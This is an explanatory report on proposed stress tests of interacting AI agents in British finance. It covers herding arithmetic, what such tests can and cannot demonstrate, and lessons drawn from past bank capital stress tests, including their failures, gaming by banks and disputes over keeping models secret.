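# What regulator-mandated stress tests of interacting AI agents can demonstrate

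## What is being proposed, and what a test can claim to show

An *AI agent* is a system built on an AI model that takes a series of actions, such as trades or payments, towards a goal without needing approval for each one. A program that watches the market, decides to sell and sends the orders is an agent, but a chatbot that only suggests which shares to sell is not. Financial firms often buy the model, or the finished agent, from a *vendor*, and competing firms can end up buying from the same one.

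A *stress test* is an exercise that puts a firm or system through a severe but plausible scenario and records what happens. Central banks have long used such tests to check whether a bank has enough capital to get through a deep recession. Since January 2026, British lawmakers and regulators have been arguing about what a stress test of AI in finance should look like. Much of the difficulty is that agents deal with other agents. A bank's payment agent may receive instructions from a shopper's agent, and a fund's trading agent sells to whatever is buying. A *counterpart agent* is one that a firm's own agent deals with but that another firm or vendor controls. The firm does not own it and usually cannot inspect how it works, and its vendor can change it overnight.

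In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned other central bankers that if trading agents respond in similar ways to the same triggers, they could amplify volatility in a stress (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). This is usually called *herding*, which means many participants acting alike at the same time, either because they copy one another or because they share a design. Herding does its damage through an *endogenous response*, a reaction by participants that changes the conditions all of them face. For example, selling lowers the price, which causes more selling.

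The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, returned to the subject in November. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee thought that widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave firms and regulators less time to react, even if each agent pursues the objectives its owner intended. If that is right, a firm's agent can contribute to a wider failure even when the firm has tested it thoroughly and found nothing wrong.

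### The Treasury Committee's demand and the Bank's reply

The Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British finance, called for the tests. The inquiry page, UK Parliament's *AI in financial services* (2025), dates the Committee's report to 20 January 2026. The MPs accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach. According to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026), they urged the Bank and the FCA to start running AI-specific stress tests that would help firms prepare for market shocks triggered by automated systems.

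The recommendation is short and narrower than the headlines suggest. Regulators would run the tests to assess firms' readiness for AI-driven market shocks. It sets no pass mark and does not require firms to certify an agent before using it. The Committee has no power to create legal obligations, as the law firm HFW points out in *AI in financial services*, so the "must" in its recommendation is advice.

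The Bank answered in a letter dated 1 April 2026, which the Committee published on 16 April. In the letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the "wait and see" charge. She agreed that stress testing and scenario analysis are valuable, particularly when nobody knows how AI's capabilities and use will develop, and listed work the Bank already had under way. She did not promise a new, separate AI stress test. She judged from the evidence at that point that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would threaten the system, but that the risk was likely to grow, potentially fast. The FPC had asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

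### Three exercises under one name

Reporters combined separate items on Breeden's list. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) described the Bank as testing AI risks through scenario analysis and simulations. MPA's *Bank of England to stress test AI risk to UK’s financial system* reported that the Bank would add AI to its future stress tests and work with other central banks to stress test herding. Six months later, the headline of Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) described the Bank as still considering the idea. A reader of all three could wonder whether the test existed. Identifying the part AI plays in each piece of work clears up the confusion.

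In its scenario analysis, the Bank of England considers AI as an investment. Its analysts work through the range of plausible outcomes for the economy and core financial markets as money flows into AI and businesses adopt it. The concern is a sharp fall in the price of AI-related assets at a time when AI companies are borrowing more and in more complicated ways. The Bank's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) sets out how this could happen. Share prices depend on forecasts of strong earnings growth, which in turn depend on building the infrastructure, continued finance and the pace of adoption. If investors lost faith in those forecasts, they would sell, and concentrated holdings and borrowed money would deepen the fall. This could happen even if no bank used AI agents.

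In the cyber and operational tests, AI is mainly a tool that attackers use. The Bank of England's main instrument is the Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, or CORST. In the 2022 round, which ran under an earlier name, the Bank asked firms to model a disruption that corrupted data in a retail payments scheme. The 2024 round covered wholesale services, and participants supplied data and discussed in workshops how they would respond. In the round launched in April 2026, the scenario is that a cloud provider and other outside suppliers fail, and the Bank plans to publish its findings in summer 2027, according to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*.

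The Bank has also announced a separate test for 2027, which is easy to confuse with this one. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the 2027 round will include threats from frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, and will examine how institutions would cope with sophisticated cyber incidents and the resulting loss of service. The findings due in summer 2027 will concern cloud failure, and the frontier AI exercise will come alongside or after them. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a joint group of authorities and industry, has already published two severe but plausible scenarios in which attackers use new AI tools, so firms can rehearse something similar now. If the 2027 round keeps the 2024 format, people will use spreadsheets to work out how an attack would affect their firms, and the firms' AI agents will not interact with each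 other.

AI is a market participant only in the simulations. The Bank is working with foreign counterparts to find out when trading agents herd, partly through Project Logos, a simulated market in which AI agents manage portfolios. Breeden said such work could explore remedies such as having designers write public policy objectives into agents' goals, or having authorities install market-wide guardrails comparable to the circuit breakers that halt trading after a steep fall. She also pointed to the Bank's experience with structured exercises in which firms react over several rounds as they learn of one another's actions.

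These simulations come closest to what the Committee had in mind, if its phrase about market shocks triggered by automated systems is taken literally. They are also the least like an ordinary test, because they are research into how a certain kind of agent behaves, and no firm passes or fails.

### Who has to test against a stranger's agent

None of the three exercises requires a firm to test its agent against another firm's. The Bank does the scenario analysis itself. It invites systemically important firms to join CORST in rotation, and they take part voluntarily. Breeden describes the simulations as work among authorities and does not mention requiring firms to submit the agents they actually use.

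The FCA came nearer in November 2026, when it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a statement of expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) summarises these expectations in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. A regulated firm and its senior managers stay responsible for compliance whether they built the AI system or bought it. The firm should be able to show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and what controls will manage those risks in real time and in stress situations. Firms should also prepare to deal with customers' agents by having a way to recognise an agent, check what its owner has consented to and what it may do, and decide whether to accept payments on its instruction.

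A conscientious firm might conclude from this that it should test its systems against customers' agents. According to Albu, the FCA leaves that conclusion to the firm. It offers help with testing through its AI Lab and plans a policy sprint on agents. Some institutions have instead restricted third-party automated access to customer accounts. This is simpler than testing because it keeps customers' agents out, but it also prevents customers from using those agents with their accounts.

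Several authorities outside Britain have related rules or programmes, but none of the four described here is, on its face, a duty to test against a counterpart's agent. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires larger financial firms to undergo cyber attacks simulated by human security testers at least every three years, and to include their technology suppliers where the scope of the test covers them. European and British rules also require firms to test trading algorithms before using them. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025, but its guidelines are not legally binding. Banks in Hong Kong can choose to try out generative AI in a sandbox that the Hong Kong Monetary Authority opened in 2024. A duty to test against a counterpart's agent could still exist in those places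 or elsewhere, because supervisors also set requirements through licence conditions and letters to individual firms, and the rules on agents were changing through 2026.

The international standard is even less binding. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities across the G20, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, chairs the Board. According to Business Quarter, there are 12 practices, and their subjects include management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. The Board cannot make law, so a practice on testing would become a duty only if a national regulator wrote it into a rulebook. That regulator would then have to decide how much of the outside world a firm's test must include.

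That decision is hard because a firm cannot simply borrow its competitors' agents. It could use a *stand-in agent*, which the tester builds or buys to replace an agent it cannot obtain. A stand-in is cheap and always available, but it may behave nothing like the original. A vendor could instead supply a *sealed vendor model*, a working copy of its system that others can run in a test but cannot inspect. This protects the vendor's secrets and gives the firm the system's real behaviour, as long as the copy is kept up to date. A regulator could also keep a collection of *held-out agents*, which the firm's developers do not encounter until the test. These are meant to show whether the firm's agent can deal with unfamiliar agents or has only adapted to the ones it practised with.

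### How much firms have handed over

How pressing all this is depends on what agents are doing now. The best British figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank ran jointly with the FCA and published on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports its results on agents. The regulators heard from 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire with its detailed section on agents. Of those 105:

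| What the firm lets agents do | Share of full-survey respondents |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, so that some actions need a person's approval | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement (broad autonomy) | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one firm can have agents of several kinds. The first row also includes software that only supports human decisions, which is a loose use of the word "agent" because a person takes the last step. The 2% share for broad autonomy is about two of the 105 firms. Even counting plans for the following year, no more than 9% of respondents expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

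On those numbers, Britain is some way from having a market in which dozens of trading agents trigger one another's trades. The FPC took the same view in November, judging that agents had a limited place in systemically important functions. The survey is small, relies on self-reporting, and covers only British regulated firms, whose counterparties in London trades may be anywhere. Still, it is evidence against claims that agents already run the market. The limited use of agents so far is also a reason to work out the tests early, because a regulator who finds a problem will have a much harder time asking firms to stop using agents once they have built their operations around them.

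The survey's figures on suppliers are more worrying. Third parties provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, but 53% of those that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% two years before. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of cloud and computing relationships. Some 34% of respondents cited limited transparency into external systems as an obstacle to using them. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times coverage, reports that in the same survey only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier.

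Most firms, then, do not know how the systems they have bought work internally, and they know even less about the systems other firms have bought. A firm that had to test its agent against other firms' agents would start with a poor understanding of even its own.

### Agents that pass alone and fail together

A little arithmetic shows why it is not enough to test agents singly. Suppose that bad news lowers the price of an asset by an amount *s*, and that *n* agents are watching the price. Each agent sells as the price falls, and its selling adds *b* times the total fall, whatever that total turns out to be. Write *T* for the total fall. It consists of the original shock plus the contributions of all *n* agents:

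*T* = *s* + *nbT*

Solving for *T* gives

*T* = *s* / (1 − *nb*)

as long as *nb* is smaller than 1. Let the shock be 2% and let *b* be 0.15, figures chosen only for illustration.

| Number of agents | *nb* | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 2.35% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 3.64% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 8% |
| 6 | 0.90 | 20% |
| 7 | 1.05 | no limit |

When a firm tests its agent alone in a simulated market, news that would otherwise cause a 2% fall causes a 2.35% fall. A supervisor could reasonably call that difference harmless. With five such agents in the market, the same news causes an 8% fall, even though each agent would have passed the test on its own.

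The jump occurs because each round of selling is smaller than the last with five agents but bigger with seven. With five, the first 2% drop prompts sales that take off another 1.5%, those prompt a further 1.125%, and the rounds shrink until they add up to 8%. With seven, the first 2% prompts 2.1%, then about 2.2%, and the first ten rounds, counting the original shock, come to about 25%. A price cannot fall by more than 100%, so in a real market something would stop the fall: bargain hunters would arrive, the sellers would run out of things to sell, or the exchange would halt trading. The formula describes a mechanism and is not a forecast, because it leaves these out and assumes that *b* stays the same however far the price has dropped and that agents never learn.

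Even this crude formula shows how little a firm can infer from its own result. Suppose a vendor updates its agent and *b* rises from 0.15 to 0.20. In a test of one agent, the fall grows from 2.35% to 2.5%, which a tester could easily attribute to noise. But if five firms use that agent, the update raises *nb* to 1 and the spiral has no limit. Supplier concentration matters here because one update reaches all five firms on the same day.

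When agents differ, the sum of their individual *b*'s replaces *nb*, and an agent that buys when prices fall has a negative *b*. Adding two such buyers, each with a *b* of −0.10, to the five sellers reduces the total fall from 8% to about 4.4%, so the choice of counterparts nearly halves the result without any change to the agent under test. A firm might measure its own *b* well, but it can't measure the others by itself. Someone has to supply those values or the agents themselves, and a firm with an interest in the outcome could choose stand-ins that buy when prices fall.

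### Four claims, and the evidence each one needs

When a regulator announces that a group of agents has passed a stress test, most people will conclude that the agents are safe. That is the strongest of four claims a test might support, and the other three are easier to establish.

The most modest claim a test can support is that a failure is possible. One run is enough to show this, if the tester records it well enough for others to repeat it. If seven agents in a simulator produce a spiral, then agents of that kind can produce one. To apply this result to a real market, the tester must also argue that the same conditions could arise there, for example that seven firms might run such agents on one asset when there are few buyers. A hundred runs without a spiral do not show that one is impossible, because the tester may never have tried the mix of agents that sets one off. Showing that a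 failure is possible is enough for the Treasury Committee's stated purpose of building readiness, because firms can rehearse for an event without knowing how likely it is.

A test may also support the claim that one design is better than another. The tester puts both designs through the same scenarios, against the same counterparts, and changes nothing else. If one design has a *b* of 0.15 and the other a *b* of 0.10, five agents of the first design turn a 2% shock into a fall of 8%, and five of the second turn it into a fall of 4%. Such a ranking can hold even when the model is quite inaccurate. With a 3% shock, for example, the falls become 12% and 6%, and the second design is still better. But rankings sometimes reverse. An agent that holds through small falls and then sells everything once the price is down 5% will look better than a steady seller in a mild test, and much worse in a severe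 one. The evidence therefore has to cover a range of shocks and counterparts, and a careful tester reports where the ranking changes. The Bank's question about which features of an agent's design drive herding calls for this kind of comparison.

It takes far more evidence to show that failures are rarer than a stated rate. Suppose a regulator wants to know that agents fail in fewer than one stress episode in 1,000. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failure in *N* independent runs would be 0.999 to the power *N*, which drops below 5% only when *N* reaches about 3,000. So the firm needs roughly 3,000 runs without a failure to make the claim with 95% confidence. If one run fails, it needs about 4,700 in total. Computers can handle that many runs, but it is harder to make them independent and similar to the episodes that will occur. If all 3,000 runs use the same five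 counterpart agents, they show a lot about behavior with those five but very little about behavior with a sixth. For predicting behavior with unfamiliar agents, the sample size is closer to five than to 3,000.

A further doubt, *model uncertainty*, is about whether the model used in a test represents the real system, rather than about which scenario will occur. More runs cannot remove it. If a tester simulates five agents without knowing that seven firms have deployed them, extra runs give a more precise estimate of the failure rate in a five-agent market, not in the real one. Evidence for a failure rate must therefore include some check of the model against real events, and markets full of AI agents have so far had few episodes of severe stress to check against. A rule that made a low failure rate the condition for deploying an agent would depend on this missing evidence.

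Calling the system safe means claiming that it will not fail in any condition it will meet, including conditions nobody has tested and with agents nobody has built yet. No set of test runs can establish that, but a limit that holds whatever the agents do sometimes can. Suppose an exchange admitted at most eight agents to a market and enforced a cap on selling that kept each agent's *b* at or below 0.10. The sum of these values could then never exceed 0.8, and a 2% shock could never grow beyond 10%, for any mixture of vendors and after any update. The assurance would come from the cap and the algebra, and tests would be used to check whether the cap holds when agents push against it and whether prices in that market respond to selling as the algebra assumes.

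## Bank capital stress tests: passing the test and failing anyway

Supervisors have tested banks' capital for much longer than anyone has tested AI agents, and some of the institutions that passed needed a rescue within months. *Capital* is the funding a bank gets from its shareholders, including profits they have left in the business. It absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything, so a bank with too little capital can become insolvent in a recession. A capital stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a recession.

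### From a recession to a ratio

In every stress test, the tester chooses four elements: the exposures to test, a scenario, a model that turns the scenario into losses, and a measure of the outcome. This list comes from *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2012), a review for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs one of the best-known bank stress tests every year. Its 2026 scenario is a severe global recession in which unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39% (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Fed uses models to estimate each bank's losses on loans and trading positions, and its income over the same period. Losses reduce the bank's capital and income adds to it. The capital ratio is the remaining capital divided by the bank's *risk-weighted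 assets*, a total in which riskier assets count for more.

Here is the sum for an imaginary bank, leaving out tax and changes in the size of its business:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Starting capital | $60bn, or 12% of $500bn in risk-weighted assets |
| Loan losses | $28bn, or 7% of $400bn in loans |
| Trading losses | $7bn |
| Income during the recession | $20bn |
| Capital left | 60 − 28 − 7 + 20 = $45bn |
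| Ratio after the recession | 45 / 500 = 9% |

The minimum is 4.5% for every large US bank, so this one passes. The result also affects how much capital the bank must hold in normal times. ABA Banking Journal's *Federal Reserve announces final individual capital requirements for large banks* (2024) lists a "stress capital buffer" on top of the minimum. The buffer equals the fall in the ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends, and is never less than 2.5%. Here the ratio falls by 3 points, and dividends of $2.5bn add half a point, so the requirement is 4.5 + 3.5 = 8%. A bank that drops below its requirement faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. If the Federal Reserve's model put loan losses at 6% instead of 7%, the requirement would fall to 7.2% and the bank could pay its shareholders another $4bn, so banks care about the details of the model even when they are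 sure to pass.

Every step of a stress test involves model uncertainty. The tester starts with a bank's loans on one date and has to guess what the bank will do next. To build the scenario, the tester must estimate how far house prices fall when unemployment reaches 10%. The loss rate is based on how past borrowers behaved, and the imaginary bank would fail if the true rate were above about 12.6%. Income depends on interest rates. Rates fell by less in the 2026 scenario than in the 2025 one, which reduced the banks' projected gains on bonds but raised their projected interest income. Accounting rules determine which losses affect the capital ratio. The pass mark also rests on an assumption, because depositors may leave long before a bank's ratio drops to 4.5%.

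Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, calculated in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that using proposed new models of credit, market and operational losses in the 2024 or 2025 test would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, equal to roughly $115bn of capital. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its income model to offset most of this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last. One point is a large difference, given that losses of more than $708bn in the 2026 test lowered the banks' combined ratio by only 1.6 points, and all 32 banks passed. Borio and colleagues point out that testers nevertheless tend to publish a single figure for each bank, with no margin of error.

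Who runs the models also matters. In a top-down test, the supervisor applies its own models to the banks' data. In a bottom-up test, each bank applies its own models to a common scenario, and the supervisor adds up the results. Comparing the banks' results can reveal implausible ones, such as several banks each expecting to gain market share in the same crisis. A regulator that let firms test their own AI agents could compare their reports in the same way.

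### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: a model nobody updated

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy American home loans from lenders and guarantee them against default. In 1992 Congress created a regulator for the two companies, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to build a stress test. The companies would have to hold enough capital to survive ten years of bad credit and interest rate conditions, plus another 30% of that amount for management and operations risk.

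The test took effect in 2002. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) reports that both companies passed comfortably in all 24 quarters up to June 2008. On 6 September 2008 the government deemed them insolvent and took control. They eventually received $187.5bn from the Treasury.

Frame and colleagues rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. They first ran OFHEO's default model on the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred, so any remaining error had to come from the model rather than the scenario. At the end of 2007, the model predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years, but about 2% did. Over the whole crisis, defaults ran at four to five times the predicted rate.

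OFHEO had estimated the model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. In data from before 2000, borrowers who financed more than 90% of a home's price were about four times as likely to default as those who financed less than 60%, but in data from 2001 to 2008 they were 16 times as likely. When Frame and colleagues re-estimated the model every quarter, they cut the forecast error after 2006 by about half. Adding information such as local unemployment and county-level house prices improved the forecasts further.

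They then ran OFHEO's stress scenario through each version. The companies had to hold capital equal to at least 0.45% of their guarantees, so an estimated loss above that figure would have been a warning.

| Version of the default model | When the estimated loss passed 0.45% | Estimated loss when the government took control |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
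| Re-estimated, with added information | Near the end of 2007 | 3.7% |

The original model gave its warning in the same quarter as the rescue. An up-to-date one would have given OFHEO most of a year.

The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO had copied the path of house prices in Texas and its neighbours from 1984 to 1993, when prices there fell 11% from peak to trough, but national prices fell 18% after 2006. Worse, prices in the scenario rose slightly for the first ten quarters, when new mortgages are most likely to go bad. Given the actual path of prices, the best of the three models would have shown the shortage of capital at the end of 2006. Frame and colleagues criticise the rising start but are more forgiving about the size of the fall. A regulator could always choose a scenario harsh enough to rule out failure, but the cost might exceed the benefit.

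The remaining weakness was that OFHEO tested only the loans already on the books, yet more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Even the improved test implied that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. Government auditors had looked at this gap in 2002 and advised OFHEO to leave it, because any assumption about future loans would be speculative. Anyone who tests an AI agent must also either ignore future updates or guess at them, since the version tested is rarely the version in use a year later.

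All three parts of the test were therefore at fault, but Frame and colleagues put most of the blame on the model.

### Dexia and Silicon Valley Bank: the wrong danger

Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that specialised in lending to local governments, was one of 90 banks in the European Banking Authority's test of July 2011. The pass mark was a core capital ratio of 5% at the end of a simulated two-year downturn, and Dexia's was 10.4%. By October it needed a rescue. Belgium bought Dexia's Belgian bank for €4bn, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90bn of the group's borrowing.

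Dexia had funded long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing. As investors grew afraid of Greek and other government debt, they stopped renewing the short-term loans, and Dexia ran out of ways to fund itself. The test's main fault was that its pass mark covered only losses and capital, while Dexia's immediate problem was cash, so even a perfect model of loan losses could have given it a pass. The scenario was also at fault because it included no government default. Borio and colleagues, in a review published three months after the rescue, judged that the modelling of liquidity, a bank's ability to meet payments as they fall due, was still at a preliminary stage.

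Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 without ever having taken the Federal Reserve's stress test. Under rules from 2019, banks with assets between $100bn and $250bn took the test only every second year, and banks new to this group were given time to prepare. Silicon Valley Bank had grown to $209bn in assets, and its first test was due in 2024.

The bank had bought long-term bonds while interest rates were low. When rates rose, the bonds lost value, and by the end of 2022 its unrecognised losses were almost as large as its capital. On 9 March depositors withdrew $42bn, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

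An earlier test would probably not have exposed the danger. The Federal Reserve's severe scenarios in those years paired a deep recession with short-term interest rates close to zero or falling towards it. Low rates raise bond prices, so these scenarios would have increased the value of the holdings that caused the bank to fail. Accounting rules also allowed the bank to carry most of its bonds at their purchase price, which kept the losses out of its capital ratio until it sold them. Both the test's coverage and its scenarios were at fault, and fixing the coverage alone would have achieved little.

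In 2024 the Federal Reserve added exploratory scenarios, including one with rising rates, but the results did not affect capital requirements. In the main scenario for 2026, interest rates still fell. Preparing for a severe recession is reasonable, but a bank's result in that scenario gives little information about how the bank would fare if rates rose.

### Reassurance before a crisis and during one

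In August 2008 the International Monetary Fund reported that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient. The country's three largest banks collapsed that October. Borio and colleagues cite this example in their review, and write that they know of no test of a whole banking system before the crisis that found the weaknesses building up. They think the tests made matters worse by giving policymakers and investors a false sense of security.

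They partly blame the models. Most are roughly linear, so doubling the shock doubles the loss. In a financial crisis, ordinary shocks can do enormous damage because firms react to one another, and the models mostly leave those reactions out. Barr makes the same complaint about the American test, which omits the contagion that would follow if several large banks got into trouble together. A tester using such a model has to assume a gigantic shock to produce serious losses. Yet *Macro stress tests and crises* (Alfaro and Drehmann, 2009) compared simple stress tests with a large sample of real banking crises and found that many of the crises did not begin with a collapse in output. It also found that scenarios drawn from past data were usually too mild unless the economy was already weak.

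New products make the problem harder because they have no history of bad years. Borio and colleagues illustrate this with securities backed by loans, which banks before 2007 often treated in their tests like corporate bonds with the same credit rating. In their example, Borio and colleagues set defaults at the highest rate ever recorded for corporate bonds of each rating, essentially the rate of the Great Depression. For the bonds that did not default, they assumed a price fall three times as bad as the worst year since 1990. These assumptions would have looked absurdly harsh in early 2007, but actual losses were worse in every rating category except the safest. AI agents also have no history of bad years, and a tester who relies instead on data from human traders or older algorithms may be just as wrong.

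The second part of their explanation is timing. In a boom, borrowers repay, asset prices rise and banks report good profits, so the starting figures look healthiest when the danger is greatest. It is also hard to persuade anyone to accept a frightening scenario. Before the crisis, the gap between interbank rates and expected central bank rates, one measure of banks' borrowing costs, was usually 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points. During the crisis it exceeded 3 points, a figure few bankers would have taken seriously in 2006.

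This record is damning, but it is one-sided because it counts only failures. It omits banks that did badly in a test, raised capital and then survived the next recession, and nobody knows how many such banks there are.

The strongest counterexample is the test that the US government announced in February 2009, in the middle of the crisis, for the 19 American banks with assets above $100bn. In May, supervisors published the results for each bank and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75bn. Frame and colleagues report that the test was widely seen as credible and as having reduced uncertainty about the banks. Its defenders credit the detailed disclosure, which let investors see how supervisors had reached their figures, and the Treasury's promise beforehand to supply any capital that a bank needed but could not raise privately.

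Borio and colleagues accept this example. They argue that by 2009 the weak points were obvious, nobody needed persuading that a severe scenario was plausible, and supervisors had more bargaining power than the banks. They also think a public source of capital is essential, because without one investors will suspect the authorities of making the test lenient to avoid a bill they cannot pay. Dexia's test also came during a crisis, and the European authorities published a great deal of data, but no single treasury backed all 90 banks.

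The test and the Treasury's promise of capital arrived together, so no one can say how much each contributed to the recovery in confidence. The Treasury learned from the test where capital might be needed. But investors who trusted the promise did not have to trust the loss estimates, because the Treasury would cover a shortfall whether or not the estimates were right. Part of the assurance therefore came from a commitment outside the test, as it does when an exchange enforces a cap on selling.

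### How banks adapt to a test they know

Banks know when the test will take place and what it measures. Barr's statement lists several ways they could use that knowledge, especially if they could also see the models. A bank can make its balance sheet look safer just before the test date. It can buy a temporary hedge that reduces its losses in the official scenario, even if it could not maintain that hedge in a real crisis. It can also move into assets whose risks the official model underestimates.

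Suppose the imaginary bank from earlier moves $50bn from ordinary loans into a riskier kind. The Federal Reserve's model predicts that in a recession the ordinary loans would lose 7% and the riskier ones 5%. The bank also expects to lose 7% on the ordinary loans, but privately expects to lose 10% on the riskier ones. The switch improves the bank's test result by cutting the predicted losses by $1bn, even though it raises the losses the bank itself expects by $1.5bn.

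Barr warns that if every large bank reads the same model, they may all buy the same underpriced asset. He also warns of a "model monoculture", in which banks stop developing their own ways of measuring risk and rely on the official one. The test would then encourage herding. Barr also expects banks to hold less capital above their requirement once they can easily predict the result.

These are forecasts by an opponent of disclosure. According to Barr, the Federal Reserve acknowledged that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate by how much. Supporters of disclosure say supervisors can guard against gaming by watching for changes in banks' portfolios during regular examinations, according to remarks reported in February 2026 by GARP, an association of risk managers. That puts a heavy burden on examiners, who would have to notice risks that the official model misses.

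### Whether to publish the model

In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) analyse mathematically whether a regulator should keep its model secret to discourage gaming. In their setting, revealing the model invites gaming, but hiding it may deter banks from investments that would benefit society.

Fear of failing a secret test can stop a bank from making a useful loan. Suppose a bank expects to earn $10m from the loan but thinks there is a 30% chance that the secret model projects heavy losses on such loans, in which case failing the test would cost it $50m. The expected cost is $15m, more than the loan would earn, so the bank turns it down. There was a 70% chance that the regulator had no objection to the loan, and in that case publishing the model would have let it go ahead.

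The regulator could also reassure the bank by making the test easier. Even with that option, Leitner and Williams show that some disclosure may be the better policy, for instance when banks have a strong appetite for risk or when a capital shortage does little harm. Under some conditions, the best policy is to reveal the model on one side of a threshold and conceal it on the other. Their results support partial secrecy under certain conditions, but not complete secrecy as a general rule.

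Others want disclosure so that outsiders can check the regulator's work. Kupiec argues in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that little is known about the accuracy of supervisors' models because confidentiality prevents independent verification. Inaccurate models could then push banks into the wrong kinds of lending without anyone being able to show it. Banks also say they cannot plan their capital sensibly without understanding how the Federal Reserve calculates the requirement.

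OFHEO's history supports both camps. The law required OFHEO to publish enough detail for anyone with the data to repeat the test. It printed every scenario, equation and parameter in the government's official journal, so Frame and colleagues could later work out what had gone wrong. But publication also made changing the model slow and formal. Frame and colleagues think the disclosure rules turned the test into a compliance exercise and weakened the companies' incentive to manage risk themselves. OFHEO had other reasons for caution, since it depended on Congress for its budget and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had powerful allies there. The case therefore does not prove that publishing a model prevents it from being updated, but it does show how a published model can become outdated.

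Until 2018, the Federal Reserve gave only a broad description of its stress test models, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). From 2019 it released more about certain equations and variables, along with results for hypothetical loan portfolios, but still withheld the full models. Banking and business groups sued in December 2024. They claimed that this secrecy broke the law on how federal agencies make rules, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*.

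In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed opening its stress tests to public scrutiny. It published its models and asked for comments on them, on its framework for designing scenarios, and on the 2026 scenarios. The vote was six to one. Barr, who voted against, objected that the Federal Reserve had disclosed the models before asking whether it should, and that it could not undo the disclosure.

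The change had an effect before it was final. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) voted to keep banks' stress buffers unchanged until 2027, when it could calculate new ones using models revised in response to public comments. As a result, the June test, which projected $708bn of losses, changed no bank's requirement. Barr dissented again in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), arguing that the tests were already stagnating as he had predicted.

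The board approved the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by six votes to one, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. A Chinese-language report by 鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, sets out the details. The Federal Reserve will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. Banks with large trading operations will face two sets of market shocks a year, and the set that causes the larger loss will count. From 2028 the Federal Reserve will base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two results. It expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without changing the overall level much.

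FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes* describes Barr's alternative, which was to stop using the test results to set binding capital requirements. Supervisors could then change the scenarios and models freely, and banks would gain less from gaming them. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official quoted by 鲍, similarly wants to use the tests to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. But a bank could then more easily ignore a bad result.

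A regulator that tests AI agents will face the same choice about whether to publish the counterpart agents it uses in the test. Developers can tune their own agents to published counterparts, but a firm that fails against undisclosed ones may reasonably ask whether they resembled anything in the market. The regulator could publish each set after using it and then build a new one, but only if its rules allow quick changes, which OFHEO's rules made very difficult.

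### Which of the four claims the tests supported

Bank capital tests give their clearest evidence when a bank does badly. In the 2009 test, ten of the 19 banks needed more capital to withstand a deeper recession, which supported the claim that failure was possible. That conclusion depended on the loss estimates, but the estimates did not have to be exact to justify raising money during a crisis.

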